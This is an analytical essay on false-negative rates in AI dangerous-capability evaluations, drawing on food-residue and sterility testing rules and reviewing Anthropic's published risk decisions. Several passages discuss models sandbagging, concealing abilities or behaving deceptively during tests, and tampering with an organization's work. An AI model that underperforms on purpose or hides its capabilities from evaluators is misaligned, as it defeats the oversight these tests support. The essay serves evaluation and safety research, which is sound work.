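In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) predict how a model will respond to many more requests than the tester has tried. For each request in a small set, they estimate the probability p that the model will produce the harmful output. They then fit a straight line to the ten highest probabilities, relating −log(−log p) to the logarithm of the number of requests. Extending the line gives the highest probability to expect in a much larger set.

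Suppose the most effective of 100 requests works 0.01% of the time, and the most effective of 1,000 works 0.1% of the time (invented figures). The natural logarithm of the success rate goes from −9.2 to −6.9, so its size shrinks by a quarter. If it shrinks by a quarter with each further tenfold increase in requests, the logarithm reaches −3.9 at 100,000 requests, and the most effective of those should work about 2% of the time.

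When Jones and colleagues used 900 requests to forecast the risk from 90,000, 86% of their misuse forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value. Across a wider range of settings, forecasts for the single most effective request were within a factor of ten 72% of the time, and too low 34% of the time. A factor of ten is a wide margin of error for ruling out a danger. The method also assumes that users will send the same kinds of requests as the tester and will not adapt them to the model's answers.

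This method cannot be applied to the intrusion suite's results as they stand, because every estimated probability is zero and zero has no logarithm. Jones and colleagues mostly avoid the problem by calculating how likely the model is to produce a particular sentence or keyword, without waiting for it to do so. A long intrusion has no single correct output whose probability could be calculated. The developer could instead record how many steps the model completes, but it would first have to show, on other models, that partial progress predicts full success.

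### A trial that found no difference

When people do the work, the equivalent of zero successes is a trial in which people with the model do no better than people without it. The 153-person laboratory trial mentioned earlier is an example. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports that 4 of the 77 novices with AI models completed the main sequence of tasks (5.2%), compared with 5 of the 76 who had only the internet (6.6%). The ratio of the two rates is 0.79, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.24 to 2.62.

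The trial therefore could not rule out that the models made novices 2.6 times as likely to finish. As a difference, the interval runs from about −10 to +7 percentage points. The same result would rule out an increase of 10 percentage points but not a doubling of the success rate.

Hong and colleagues had planned for much higher completion rates. They calculate that, with so few people finishing, the trial had only a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. If the models had no effect, a trial with the same low completion rate would need about 460 people in each group to have an 80% chance of excluding a doubled success rate.

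### Whether evaluations can give an upper bound

All these limits apply only to the conditions of the test. Barnett and Thiergart (2024) argue in *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* that this limitation is fundamental. A success proves that a model can do at least that much, but a failure is not strong evidence of inability, because nobody has a principled way to tell whether the tester has drawn out the model's best performance. Further training, better scaffolding or a new way of using the model could turn the failure into a success.

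On a benchmark called CyberSecEval 2, GPT-4 Turbo exploited only 5% of the vulnerabilities of one type. With a new scaffold from Project Naptime, the same model exploited 71% in a single attempt and all of them when it could try repeatedly. More attempts with the original scaffold would have narrowed the confidence interval around 5%, but the interval would still have understated what the model could do.

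Barnett and Thiergart allow one exception in principle, for misuse by people, where evaluators need only be better than the attackers at drawing out capabilities. Evaluators could have advantages such as fine-tuning or a version without safety training, provided that attackers cannot steal the model's weights. Barnett and Thiergart thought that evaluations in 2024 did not meet this condition. They see no such exception for a model acting on its own, because it might use abilities that no evaluator had found.

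The opposing view comes from work on safety cases, which are structured arguments that a system is unlikely to cause serious harm in a given setting. *Safety Cases* (Clymer, Gabrieli and colleagues, 2024) sets out an inability argument with six premises. The table shows what could support each premise for the intrusion suite.

| Premise | Possible support |
|---|---|
| A red team has identified the strategies that could cause the harm | A threat model reviewed by outside experts |
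| A model that fails the test tasks could not carry out those strategies | Evidence that the exercises are easier than real attacks |
| The model fails the tasks even after fine-tuning | Zero successes by a fine-tuned version |
| Fine-tuning reliably draws out the skill | Recovery of hidden skills in other models |
| The model will remain incapable while it is in use | Limits on new tools, further training and budgets, with an expiry date |
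| The red team is competitive with attackers and with the model at finding strategies | A comparison of their skill, access and money |

The 400 failures support only the third premise, and only if the developer fine-tuned the model first. Clymer and colleagues acknowledge that the last premise could be hard to justify, because a red team is unlikely to find the best scaffold for every task. They suggest either arguing that improvements in scaffolds will be too small to make the model dangerous, or monitoring scaffolds and reassessing the model when they improve.

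An inability argument needs a wide margin between the model's capabilities and the level of concern. The UK AI Security Institute considers such an argument good for systems with low enough capabilities, but says confidence in it should fall as results approach the threshold.

The margin needed depends on how much the result could improve with better elicitation. In AISI's tests, a larger computing budget increased the best models' time horizon about sevenfold. If the level of concern were four hours and a future improvement might be that large, the model's measured horizon would have to be below about 34 minutes. The Naptime scaffold raised success about fourteenfold, so even an upper limit of 0.75% on the success rate would not be safely below a 5% level of concern if a similar improvement were still possible.

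A score of zero does not show how far a model is from succeeding, because a model that can almost complete one exercise gets the same score as one that is nowhere near. The developer should therefore add easier exercises until the model begins to succeed. If it completes half of the 20-minute exercises and almost none of the one-hour ones, the assessor can compare that level of ability with the level that would cause concern.

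Barnett and Thiergart are right that failures alone give no upper bound on capability, but their conclusion is too strong when the tester also knows how often the test detects capable models. From the theoretical detection curve of Bova and colleagues, we can calculate how far their estimate of a model's danger might fall below the true level. At a detection rate of 2 per level, the true level is less than 1.5 levels above the estimate 95% of the time. At a rate of 0.5, the margin grows to six levels on their ten-level scale. Adding the margin to the estimate would turn a lower bound into an upper one if the detection rate were known.

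Known positives provide a rougher version of the same information. If the intrusion suite missed 34% of capable models, the upper limit from the 12 known positives, and never flagged an incapable one, a negative result would cut the odds that a model was capable to about a third. An assessor who began at even odds would still see a 25% chance that it was capable. At the estimated miss rate of 8%, that chance would be about 8%. A negative result is therefore evidence of inability, but too weak to support a release on its own when the harm could be catastrophic.

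A test that better separates dangerous models from acceptable ones would provide stronger evidence than a larger test. In Kaur's illustration, an expert campaign succeeds against 90% of dangerous models and 10% of acceptable ones, so one failed campaign shifts the odds ninefold toward the model being acceptable. If dangerous models responded harmfully to one fixed prompt in 1,000 and acceptable models to one in 2,000, it would take about 4,400 prompts without a harmful response to shift the odds as much. But the developer can learn the 90% figure only by running the campaign on models known to be dangerous.

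The inability argument is therefore most convincing for misuse by attackers with modest resources, when the model's abilities are far below the level of concern and the developer keeps the weights secure. It is least convincing for a model that might conceal its abilities. In *Towards evaluations-based safety cases for AI scheming*, Balesni, Hobbhahn and colleagues (2024) set out inability arguments for models that might secretly pursue their own goals. They concluded that developers had not yet confidently satisfied many of the assumptions these arguments require.

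## Choosing the false-negative rate an assessor should demand

The network intrusion suite could miss as many as 34% of capable models, judging by its results on 12 known positives. An assessor who finds that too high has to name an acceptable rate, preferably before seeing any results. European food law allows a similar kind of test, used by laboratories to screen meat, milk and eggs for residues of veterinary drugs, to miss at most 5% of the samples it is meant to catch.

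### The 5% rule for drug residues

European farmers may treat cows with the antibiotic ampicillin, but the milk they sell must contain no more than 4 micrograms of it per kilogram. Laboratories look for violations in two stages. A screening test picks out suspicious samples, and a confirmatory method then identifies the drug and, if necessary, measures it.

The main measure of a screening test is its detection capability (CCβ), the lowest concentration at which the test misses no more than a share β of samples. When β is 5%, CCβ is the same as the LOD95.

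The rule goes back at least to the European Commission's *Commission Decision 2002/657/EC* (2002), which required a false-negative rate below 5% at the level of interest, usually the legal limit. But the decision's method for calculating CCβ did not fit this requirement. For a drug with a legal limit, the laboratory acted only on readings more than 1.64 standard deviations above the limit, to avoid rejecting lawful samples, and added another 1.64 to get CCβ. If the limit is 100 micrograms per kilogram and the standard deviation is 10 (invented figures), the laboratory would act only on readings above 116.4, and CCβ would be 132.8. A sample at 120 would exceed the limit but still pass 36% of the time.

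The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2021/808* (2021) separated the two purposes. Confirmatory methods protect the farmer, so their false-positive rate may be at most 1% for prohibited drugs and 5% for authorized ones. To protect the consumer, screening methods for authorized drugs must have a CCβ below the legal limit. The laboratory chooses a screening target concentration and treats samples at or above it as suspicious. In the example, it would have to set the target below 83.6 to keep the CCβ, which is 1.64 standard deviations higher, below 100. The test would then miss fewer than 5% of samples at the limit.

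For a yes-or-no test, the laboratory spikes 20 clean samples at the target concentration. If the test misses no more than one, the target counts as the test's CCβ. The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2024/2052* (2024) added that, for prohibited and unauthorized drugs, a laboratory whose test misses more than one must raise the target and repeat the study.

The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/731* (2026) lets laboratories use methods validated under the 2002 rules until the end of 2027, because many had not finished revalidating after four years of work.

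A test can meet the 5% rule for one drug and fail it for another. NordVal International's *BRT MRL Screening Test* (2025) certifies a milk test in which growing bacteria turn an indicator from blue to yellow unless an antibiotic stops them. The test gave a clear positive in only 6 of 200 samples with 2 micrograms of ampicillin per kilogram, but in all 200 at 2.5, so its CCβ for ampicillin is well below the legal limit of 4. At the legal limit for sulfamethazine, another antibiotic, it gave a clear positive in only 6 of 120 samples, or 68 if doubtful results are counted as positives.

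The certificate also reports a trial in 61 laboratories with no false negatives. The trial covered four antibiotics, all of which the test detects at concentrations below their legal limits. A developer could similarly validate a broad test suite on the capability that the suite detects best, so an assessor should ask for a separate false-negative rate for each capability.

### Why 20 samples can be enough

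Twenty samples are too few to demonstrate a 5% rate. A test that misses 10% of samples has a 39% chance of missing no more than one in 20. The rule is stronger than it looks because laboratories can spike well below the legal limit. The European Union Reference Laboratories' *EURL Guidance Document on Screening Method Validation* (2023) recommends more samples as the target approaches the level of interest:

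| Target as a share of the level of interest | Spiked samples |
|---|---|
| 50% or less | 20 |
| Between 50% and 90% | 40 |
| 90% to 100% | 60 |

Suppose readings have a standard deviation of one-fifth of the legal limit (an invented figure). A laboratory spikes 20 samples at half the limit and misses one, so the true miss rate at that level could be as high as 22%. Even then, the test would miss only about 0.05% of samples at the limit itself, because the average reading there is 2.5 standard deviations higher. If the laboratory had spiked at 90% of the limit and got the same result, the miss rate at the limit could be as high as about 10%.

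A laboratory can run the larger studies in groups of 20 samples and stop early if the method is doing badly. If the laboratory allows one miss per group, a method that misses 10% of samples has only a 6% chance of passing three groups.

The samples also have to be varied. The European Union Reference Laboratories recommend 20 different samples of food where possible, or otherwise five portions from each of at least four samples. When a test reacts to a family of drugs, the laboratory should ideally validate it on the drug it detects least well. A developer could follow both practices by choosing known positives from several origins and including the kind of capable model that its suite is most likely to miss.

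The FDA sets no maximum false-negative rate for microbiological methods. Its validation subcommittee decides case by case, taking into account the intended use and the number of replicates. Considering the intended use is sensible, since in an outbreak, for example, the agency allows lightly validated methods that it would not allow for routine surveys. But the number of replicates is a poor basis for the decision, because it determines how low a rate the study can demonstrate, and consumers may need a lower one.

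### Deriving the rate from the decision

A fixed 5% takes no account of how likely the capability is or how much harm a miss would do. An assessor can allow for both by starting from the decision that the test has to support. The calculation uses four quantities:

- π is the probability, before the test, that the model has the capability at or above the level of concern.
- α is the test's false-positive rate.
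- β is its false-negative rate.
- r is the highest probability of the capability that the assessor will tolerate after a negative result.

Suppose 200 of 1,000 models are capable, so π is 20%. If α is 10%, 720 of the 800 incapable models correctly test negative. If β is 5%, 10 of the capable models also test negative. A negative result therefore leaves the assessor with a 1.4% chance (10 in 730) that the model is capable. To lower that chance to 1%, the assessor would need a test that misses only about seven of the 200 capable models, a β of 3.6%.

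In general, the probability that a model with a negative result is capable is πβ / (πβ + (1 − π)(1 − α)). Setting this to be no more than r and solving for β gives

β ≤ [r / (1 − r)] · [(1 − π)(1 − α) / π]

The table applies the formula with α at 10%. Each number in brackets is how many known positives the developer would need to test, without missing any, to show the rate at 95% confidence.

| Probability before the test (π) | Highest β if r is 1% | Highest β if r is 0.1% |
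|---|---|---|
| 5% | 17% (16) | 1.7% (174) |
| 20% | 3.6% (81) | 0.36% (830) |
| 50% | 0.91% (329) | 0.09% (3,324) |

The intrusion suite flagged 11 of 12 known positives, so its estimated miss rate is 8%, with an upper limit of 34%. If π is 20% and α is 10%, the probability that the model is capable despite a negative result is 2.3% at the estimated miss rate and 8.6% at the upper limit. Both are too high for an assessor who requires 1%.

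Instead of using the upper limit, which is deliberately cautious, an assessor could average over all the miss rates that the 12 results allow. If the assessor had considered every miss rate equally likely beforehand, the average would be 14%, and the probability after a negative result would be 3.8%. By the same method, 26 known positives with no misses would be enough for an r of 1%, instead of 81. But this smaller number depends on the starting assumption, which an assessor who expected new kinds of model to be hard to detect would not accept. The upper limit is the safer choice when a miss could be catastrophic.

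The β in the formula should be the miss rate at the level of concern, because a developer's next model is more likely to be slightly above a threshold than far above it.

β and r are also easy to confuse. The European Commission's 2021 regulation defines the β error as the probability that a sample is truly non-compliant despite a compliant result, which is a description of r. Its validation procedure measures something else, the share of spiked samples that the test misses. The difference can be large. With β at 5% and α at 10%, r is about 0.06% if one sample in 100 is non-compliant, but 5.3% if half are.

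### Who chooses r and π

The cost of a false alarm enters through r. Let F be the cost of treating a harmless model as dangerous, including delay and unnecessary safeguards. Let H be the average harm from releasing a capable model without safeguards, allowing for the chance that nobody misuses it. After a negative result, releasing the model has an expected cost of r × H, and adding safeguards has an expected unnecessary cost of (1 − r) × F. The two are equal when

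r / (1 − r) = F / H

An r of 1% therefore implies that a miss is 99 times as costly as a false alarm, and an r of 0.1% implies that it is 999 times as costly. If a false alarm cost $20 million and a miss $2 billion (invented figures), with π at 20% and α at 10%, the highest acceptable β would be 3.6%.

The test's false-positive rate, α, has a smaller effect on the acceptable β. When r is 1%, raising α from 10% to 50% would lower the acceptable β from 3.6% to 2.0%, because fewer harmless models would test negative and capable ones would make up a larger share of the negatives.

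The developer bears most of F, while the public would bear much of H, so the developer should not choose r alone. A regulator could set r for each capability and publish it before testing begins. The regulator should also consider how many decisions r will govern. If developers released 50 models, each with a 1% chance of having an undetected capability, there would be a 39% chance that at least one had it. If r were 0.1%, the chance would be 5%.

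A regulator has less need to limit the false-positive rate, α, than the false-negative rate, β. The European Union Reference Laboratories specify no acceptable false-positive rate for screening, because laboratories already want to avoid paying for unnecessary confirmatory tests. Developers have a similar incentive to avoid false alarms. But they could reduce false alarms by raising the pass mark or putting less effort into elicitation, either of which could raise β, so the regulator would have to enforce its limit on β at the same pass mark and level of elicitation effort.

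Choosing π requires a forecast, and some developers already have to make one. Under the European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025), developers must define tiers of risk based on model capabilities and estimate when they will have a model above the highest tier any of their models has reached. They can give the estimate as a probability distribution and draw on forecasts made with other developers. If the tier matched the level of concern, an assessor could read π for the planned release date from the distribution.

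But the developer has an interest in a low π. If it persuaded the assessor to accept 5% instead of 50%, it could use a test with a miss rate 19 times as high. The assessor should therefore compare the developer's forecast with independent ones, and make sure that none of them already uses the test's results, which would otherwise be counted twice. If the forecasts disagree widely, the assessor can report the highest π at which the test would still be good enough. For the intrusion suite, with β at its upper limit of 34% and r at 1%, that is only 2.6%.

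### When testing cannot reach the standard

Makers of injectable drugs work to a standard that they could never demonstrate by testing the product. For drugs sterilized in their final containers, the usual standard is a chance of no more than one in a million that a unit contains a living microorganism. The usual sterility test for a large batch covers 20 units. If 10% of the units in the batch were contaminated, all 20 would still be sterile 12% of the time. If 1% were contaminated, all 20 would be sterile 82% of the time. To demonstrate the one-in-a-million standard by sampling, a manufacturer would have to test about three million units and find every one sterile.

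Manufacturers instead validate the sterilization process by exposing unusually heat-resistant bacterial spores to it and measuring how quickly they die. Suppose that each minute at 121 °C kills 90% of the surviving spores. Starting from a million spores, an average of one would be left after six minutes. After 12 minutes, the average would be one-millionth of a spore, which means about a one-in-a-million chance that any survive. Nobody observes an event that rare, so the manufacturer measures the death rate while there are still enough survivors to count, and relies on the rate staying constant. Products usually carry fewer and less heat-resistant microorganisms than the million test spores, which adds a safety margin.

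AI developers have no process with a comparable curve. They can filter dangerous material out of the training data, for example, but nobody has shown that each further round of filtering reduces a capability by a constant factor. Evidence about how a developer trained a model can still justify a lower π. If filtered data and a small training run reduced π from 20% to 1%, the number of known positives needed for an r of 0.1% would fall from 830 to 33. An assessor should ask for a good reason to believe the 1% figure, because accepting it would remove the need for almost 800 known positives.

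### Options for a capability test

**Testing below the level of concern.** The margin that residue laboratories use would also help with AI models. In the invented graded series, the level of concern was a time horizon of four hours, and the fitted curve implied that the suite missed 11% of models at that level. If the developer added easier exercises until the suite flagged 95% of models with a two-hour horizon, and the curve kept its shape, the suite would miss about 0.8% of four-hour models.

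But the suite would also raise more false alarms, flagging about 75% of one-hour models, compared with 18% before. If all the harmless models were one-hour models, α would be 75% and the highest acceptable β for an r of 1% would fall to 1.0%, so the suite would only just pass.

A margin also makes known positives easier to find, because several two-hour models may already exist when a developer tests the first model that might reach four hours. Two-hour models are also less dangerous to build and share. But the 0.8% comes from extending a fitted curve. If 3% of capable models deliberately underperformed on every exercise, the suite would miss at least 3% of them, however wide the margin was.

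An assessor can accept a higher false-negative rate from each test if it combines tests that miss different models. Suppose it treats a model as capable if either the automated suite or a campaign by human experts flags it. If each test has an α of 10% and their false alarms are independent, the combined α is 19%, and the highest acceptable β for an r of 1% is 3.3%. If their misses are also independent, each test could miss 18% of capable models and the combination would still meet this limit. The developer could support the 18% with 16 known positives, provided that neither test missed any. To show the combined rate directly, it would need 91 known positives.

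The saving depends on the misses being independent. If each test missed 18% of capable models and the correlation between their misses was 0.3, both tests would miss 7.7% of capable models. Sixteen models with no misses provide no information about that correlation. Refusals, a weak scaffold or sandbagging could cause both tests to miss the same model, so the developer should at least use separate teams and different elicitation methods. The assessor should accept the smaller number only if there is evidence that the tests fail for different reasons.

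Screening models with a quick test and confirming the positives with a slower one reduces costs and false alarms but increases misses, because a capable model is cleared if either stage misses it. Suppose the quick test flags half of all harmless models, and the slower one wrongly confirms 10% of those. The combined false-positive rate (α) is then 5%, which raises the highest acceptable false-negative rate (β) slightly, to 3.8%. But if each stage misses 2% of the capable models that reach it, the combined miss rate is 4.0%, which is too high. The quick test therefore needs a lower miss rate than a test used alone, but it can produce many more false alarms.

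An assessor can **treat the capability as present**, as OpenAI did in August 2026 when it tightened security because it could not rule out that Astra had reached its Critical threshold for cyberattacks. This is the most practical option when the required false-negative rate is much lower than testing can demonstrate. No developer is likely to assemble 830 known positives for one capability, so an assessor who requires an r of 0.1% with π at 20% should say at the outset that a negative result on a single test will not be enough.

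If good safeguards cost less than building dozens of known positives, the developer has little reason to try to rule out a dangerous capability. It can assume the capability is present and rely on safeguards instead. But it then has to show that the safeguards work, and those tests have false negatives too, because testers who fail to break a safeguard may not have tried hard enough.

### Miss rates in AI rules

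The EU's Code of Practice sets no maximum false-negative rate. The European Commission's *Third Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) had said in March that readers should not expect performance indicators in the final version. The Code does contain numbers for effort and reporting. For example, it suggests at least 20 business days for most evaluations and requires at least five random samples of a model's inputs and outputs from each relevant evaluation. But a developer could meet both of these with a test that missed half of all capable models.

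The Code's requirements for test quality are general. Developers must make their risk tiers measurable and run evaluations that are internally valid, externally valid and reproducible. Their elicitation must be at least state-of-the-art and at least match what the relevant attackers could do. They must provide enough engineering support to find software faults and refusals that lower scores. Meeting these requirements should reduce misses but does not measure how many remain. The Code lists model organisms among its examples of evaluation methods but does not require developers to use them as known positives. It also lets developers express risk in words such as "moderate", which an assessor cannot compare with r.

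The Code does not require independent external evaluations of a new model that scores no higher than an earlier "safe reference model" on lightweight benchmarks and meets some other conditions. The reference model may never have passed the Code's full assessment. It can qualify because it was on the market before the Code's publication, as long as the developer knows enough about it and has no reasonable grounds to think its risks unacceptable. The Code requires a safety margin for measurement error in the comparison, but it does not require a test of whether the benchmarks would detect a dangerous model.

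Other guidance concentrates on how to run and report evaluations. RAND's *Preliminary suggestions for rigorous GPAI model evaluations* (2025) collects practices that may promote the same three kinds of rigor. In *What information should AI evaluators share?*, the Canadian government department ISED asks evaluators to report uncertainty, limitations and possible sources of error. The best-practice document from the international network for AI measurement (NAAIMES, 2026) does not cover how evaluators should build their own tests.

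The Code is voluntary, although CSET, a research center at Georgetown University, suggests it may shape expectations for frontier AI developers worldwide. According to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025), developers can use other appropriate methods to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. An assessor therefore cannot reject a test merely because its miss rate is above any figure in the Code.

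The Code does give an assessor grounds to ask for the rate. When developers decide whether a risk is acceptable, they must include a safety margin that accounts for under-elicitation and the "historical accuracy of similar assessments", and they must report the details of that margin to the EU's AI Office. The obvious evidence of historical accuracy is how many known positives the test has been tried on and how many it missed. For the intrusion suite, the developer would have to report one miss in 12 and explain why an 8.6% chance of releasing a capable model was acceptable.

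## Checking published claims that a model lacks a capability

An assessor often has only the developer's published report and no way to rerun the tests. Five questions about the report will show how far to trust a negative result in it:

1. Does the developer state a level, definite enough for a tester to tell which side of it a model is on?
2. Did the developer try the test on known positives?
3. Does the developer give a false-negative rate, or the data to calculate one?
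4. How many independent trials did the developer run?
5. Did the developer look for causes of misses, such as refusals, weak elicitation and sandbagging?

A claim can fail on the fourth question alone, since Bukkapatnam and Karuturi found that several widely cited negative findings were underpowered. Between May 2025 and August 2026, Anthropic published three risk decisions that relied at least partly on a model lacking some capability, each with a different kind of evidence.

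### Claude Opus 4 and biological weapons

In May 2025, Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 under AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3), a stricter set of safeguards than its earlier models had needed. According to Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025), these safeguards are meant to make catastrophic misuse harder and to protect the model's weights from theft.

Anthropic explained in its announcement that its policy required stricter safeguards for any model it had not shown to be sufficiently far below a capability threshold. It could not show that Opus 4 was far enough below the threshold for biological weapons, but it had not established that the model was dangerous. It concluded that Claude Sonnet 4, a less capable model released at the same time, was below the ASL-3 threshold, and that Opus 4 was below the next one, ASL-4.

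The policy puts the burden of proof on the developer, because an inconclusive test leads to more safeguards. The decision to apply ASL-3 to Opus 4 therefore doesn't need a false-negative rate, but the other two conclusions do, because they are rule-out claims.

The clearest numbers come from a controlled trial summarized in Anthropic's *Risk Report* (February 2026). Participants had two days to draft a plan for acquiring a biological weapon. The control group could use the internet but not Anthropic's models, and the others had Claude with its safeguards removed. The consulting firm Deloitte graded the plans.

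| | Average score | Multiple of the control score |
|---|---|---|
| Control group | 25% | 1 |
| With Claude Sonnet 4 | 42% ± 11% | 1.70 |
| With Claude Opus 4 | 63% ± 13% | 2.53 |
| ASL-3 threshold | 70% (implied) | 2.8 |

Because this level is definite, an assessor can calculate how often a test would miss a model at that level by chance. Anthropic does not explain the ± figures in its summary. If they are standard errors, a model exactly at the threshold would score as low as Opus 4 in about 30% of trials, and as low as Sonnet 4 in about 0.5%. If they are 95% margins of error, the chances are about 15% and practically zero. Both calculations treat the control group's 25% as exact. On either reading, Anthropic was right not to clear Opus 4 based on this trial, even though it scored below the threshold. Anthropic also had good evidence that Sonnet 4 was below 2.8.

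It is less clear that 2.8 was the right threshold. Stein-Perlman (2025), in *AI companies’ eval reports mostly don’t support their claims*, calls the threshold absurd and objects that Anthropic mostly did not explain what its thresholds meant or which tests had determined its conclusion. It is also hard to tell from the score how dangerous the model is. Every participant who used Opus 4 made critical errors, so a group can score 63% without producing a workable plan.

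Anthropic could have helped settle this by giving the same task to known positives, in this case people who already had the relevant expertise. If these experts had averaged 65%, a model that raised novices to their level would still have tested negative, so the threshold would have been too high. The February summary gives human baselines for some question-and-answer tests, but not for this trial.

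The other evidence on Sonnet 4 is mixed. Deloitte staff with biosecurity experience questioned both models at length and judged that Opus 4 substantially increased the risk in parts of the process, but that Sonnet 4 did not help enough to increase harm. On one of two long virology tasks, Sonnet 4 scored 0.635 against a threshold of 0.8. For the other, the summary instead gives the score of Claude Haiku 4.5, a later model that Anthropic also released without ASL-3 safeguards, because it scored higher than Sonnet 4. Its score of 0.76 leaves a small margin for a policy that requires models to be "sufficiently far below" the threshold.

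Some of the tests could no longer rule anything out. Every model beat the human experts' score of 22.1% on a set of virology questions with images, so Anthropic reported the results only as a trend. Anthropic had also said, when reporting on an earlier model, that a set of biology questions called LAB-Bench was saturated and no longer valid for ruling out the ASL-3 threshold. Stein-Perlman points out that Anthropic did not repeat this warning for the Claude 4 models and reported only that they were below the threshold.

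Stein-Perlman also rejects the argument that Sonnet 4 was safe because it was less capable than Opus 4. The objection is sound because Anthropic did not know how far above or below the threshold Opus 4 was, so a somewhat weaker model could also have been on either side.

Anthropic's *System card* (2025) reports a separate round of expert red-teaming as evidence that Opus 4 was below ASL-4. Specialists probed the model for help at that level and reached a judgment about that one model. To estimate the false-negative rate of this method, Anthropic would have needed the same specialists to test models known to be above ASL-4, and in 2025 it probably had none. The nearest equivalent in the February 2026 report is the threat of novel weapons, where Anthropic rated the risk as low "but with substantial uncertainty".

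Anthropic did address some causes of misses. It removed the safeguards in the trial, so refusals could not be mistaken for inability, and the virology scores allowed for several attempts. Neither measure would detect a model that was deliberately underperforming.

The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports that one of the stricter safeguards, the filters meant to block help with biological weapons, was not running on those chats between May 2025 and April 2026. Testing safeguards therefore has to include checking that they are switched on.

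### Claude Opus 4.6 and automated research

In its February 2026 report, Anthropic judged that AI that automates research and development posed a very low risk of catastrophe. Its reason was that Claude Opus 4.6, its most capable model at the time, was far from able to do all the work such research needs. Anthropic tested this by comparing the model with an entry-level researcher at the company.

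| Evidence | Result | Support for a negative |
|---|---|---|
| Hard subset of SWE-bench Verified, a set of software problems | Solved 21.24 of 45 on average | Unclear, because Anthropic gave no pass mark |
| First internal suite of AI research tasks | At or near the maximum on most tasks | None |
| Second internal suite | 0.613, against a rule-out mark of 0.6 | None |
| Survey of 16 technical staff | No one thought the model met the threshold | Some |
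| Pace of improvement across models | Roughly steady, with low confidence | Weak |

On the second suite, a score below 0.6 would have ruled out equivalence to an entry-level researcher. Opus 4.6 scored slightly above 0.6. This does not show that the model was equivalent, because a threshold for ruling out a capability can be well below the level of concern. The suite's designer set this threshold by judgment, so nobody can tell how far below that level it is.

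Anthropic employs entry-level researchers, so it could have used them as known positives for this test. Suppose 20 of them had taken it and averaged 0.9, with a standard deviation of 0.1 (invented figures). The model's score of 0.613 would then be almost three standard deviations below their average, which would be good evidence that it was less capable than they were. If they had averaged 0.6, the model's score would have been about the same as theirs.

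Most of the automated tests were saturated, so the claim rested mainly on the survey. METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* examines the survey in detail. METR agreed with the conclusion of Anthropic's report but judged in May 2026 that the report did not adequately support it.

The survey asked whether Opus 4.6 could become a drop-in replacement for an entry-level researcher within three months, given modest improvements to its scaffold and tools. The lowest available answer was "Unlikely within 3 mo (<50% chance)". Anthropic could therefore have reported the same result whether all 16 respondents put the chance at 40% or at 0.1%. An assessor who will tolerate only a 1% chance that a cleared model is capable can't use that answer to clear a model. METR recommended adding an option for less than 1%, or letting respondents give any percentage.

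Five of the 16 respondents at first gave a higher answer. Anthropic contacted them and reported that they had been thinking of a different or easier threshold, or had become more pessimistic about the model on reflection. METR had no reason to think Anthropic had pressed the respondents hard, though it saw only summaries of the conversations. But it thought people might feel more pressure to give a reassuring answer in a conversation than in a survey.

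Even if nobody felt any pressure, the choice of whom to follow up with was a problem because Anthropic rechecked only the answers that implied high risk. Like a laboratory that retests only its positives, it could correct false alarms but not find misses. If any of the other 11 people had misread the question in the opposite direction, their answers stayed in the count. Anthropic could have fixed this by following up with all 16.

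METR also criticized the survey's wording. Staff read at the start that the survey was a main input for ruling the next safety level in or out, and the table containing the crucial question referred to capabilities "that we don't expect to see". METR thought this wording might lead staff to understate the model's capabilities. It also doubted that they could accurately estimate AI's effect on their work, because its own trials with software developers had shown how hard that is.

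The number of respondents was a minor issue by comparison. The 16 respondents were colleagues judging the same model, so their answers were not independent, and surveying 100 would not have corrected a mistake they all shared. Anthropic could estimate the survey's miss rate by asking staff to forecast what each new model will be able to do in three months, then checking which abilities appeared. Those abilities would serve as known positives.

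METR also objected that Anthropic argued from the absence of full automation, when AI could speed up research dramatically without it. For example, AI could do all the engineering, experiments and analysis while people chose the direction. The median staff respondent thought that Opus 4.6 raised productivity by 100%, so a model can fail the replacement test and still have a large effect. METR also wanted an explicit argument for treating AI research as an early indicator for other fields, such as weapons or robotics.

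METR nevertheless agreed that the risk was very low, because of evidence from outside the report. METR's own evaluations supported that conclusion, and after months of public use there were no credible reports of Opus 4.6 automating any dangerous field of research. Based on the report alone, METR would probably have disagreed. Public use is a much larger trial than any developer could run, but the results arrive too late to inform the decision to release. They also cover only what users notice and make public.

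METR prepared two versions of its review. The updated version assumed that Anthropic would make two corrections to its report. The report would state that one of the five respondents had never directly answered the question, although it had originally counted all 16 as negative. It would also describe the scaffold improvements as "modest", the word used in the survey. METR therefore raised its rating for the presentation of the evidence to "sufficient". It kept its objections to the survey's design and to the argument, because the corrections would add no evidence. METR advised readers to refer to the original version.

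### Covert capabilities in the August 2026 report

In its next report, which covered its models up to 15 July 2026, Anthropic raised its estimate of the risk from misalignment in high-stakes settings from "very low" to "low", according to The Next Web. The worry is that a model with wide access to an organization's systems might use that access to tamper with the organization's work or decisions in a way that makes a later catastrophe more likely.

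Anthropic's August 2026 *Risk Report* sets out the case in eight claims. The first is that the models are "unlikely to have strong covert capabilities", which roughly means the ability to do harm without anyone noticing. The report also claims that severe misalignment across all of a model's behavior is very unlikely, and that safeguards would probably contain most of the harm from other kinds of misalignment.

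If the claim about covert capabilities is wrong, the evidence for several of the other claims becomes much weaker. Anthropic looks for misalignment by testing and monitoring its models, and a model that could behave deceptively during tests would pass them whether or not it was misaligned.

It therefore matters what probability "unlikely" stands for. Suppose, using invented figures, that an alignment test misses 10% of misaligned models that lack covert capabilities and 90% of those that have them, and that misaligned models are no more likely than others to have them. The test then misses 14% of misaligned models overall if "unlikely" means a 5% chance that a model has covert capabilities, and 34% if it means a 30% chance.

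Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, assessed the argument on METR's behalf in October. Their best guess was that the risk was indeed low, but mainly because the models' capabilities were limited, and less because of the safeguards and alignment training. METR's agreement therefore depended mostly on the claim that the models lacked the relevant capabilities.

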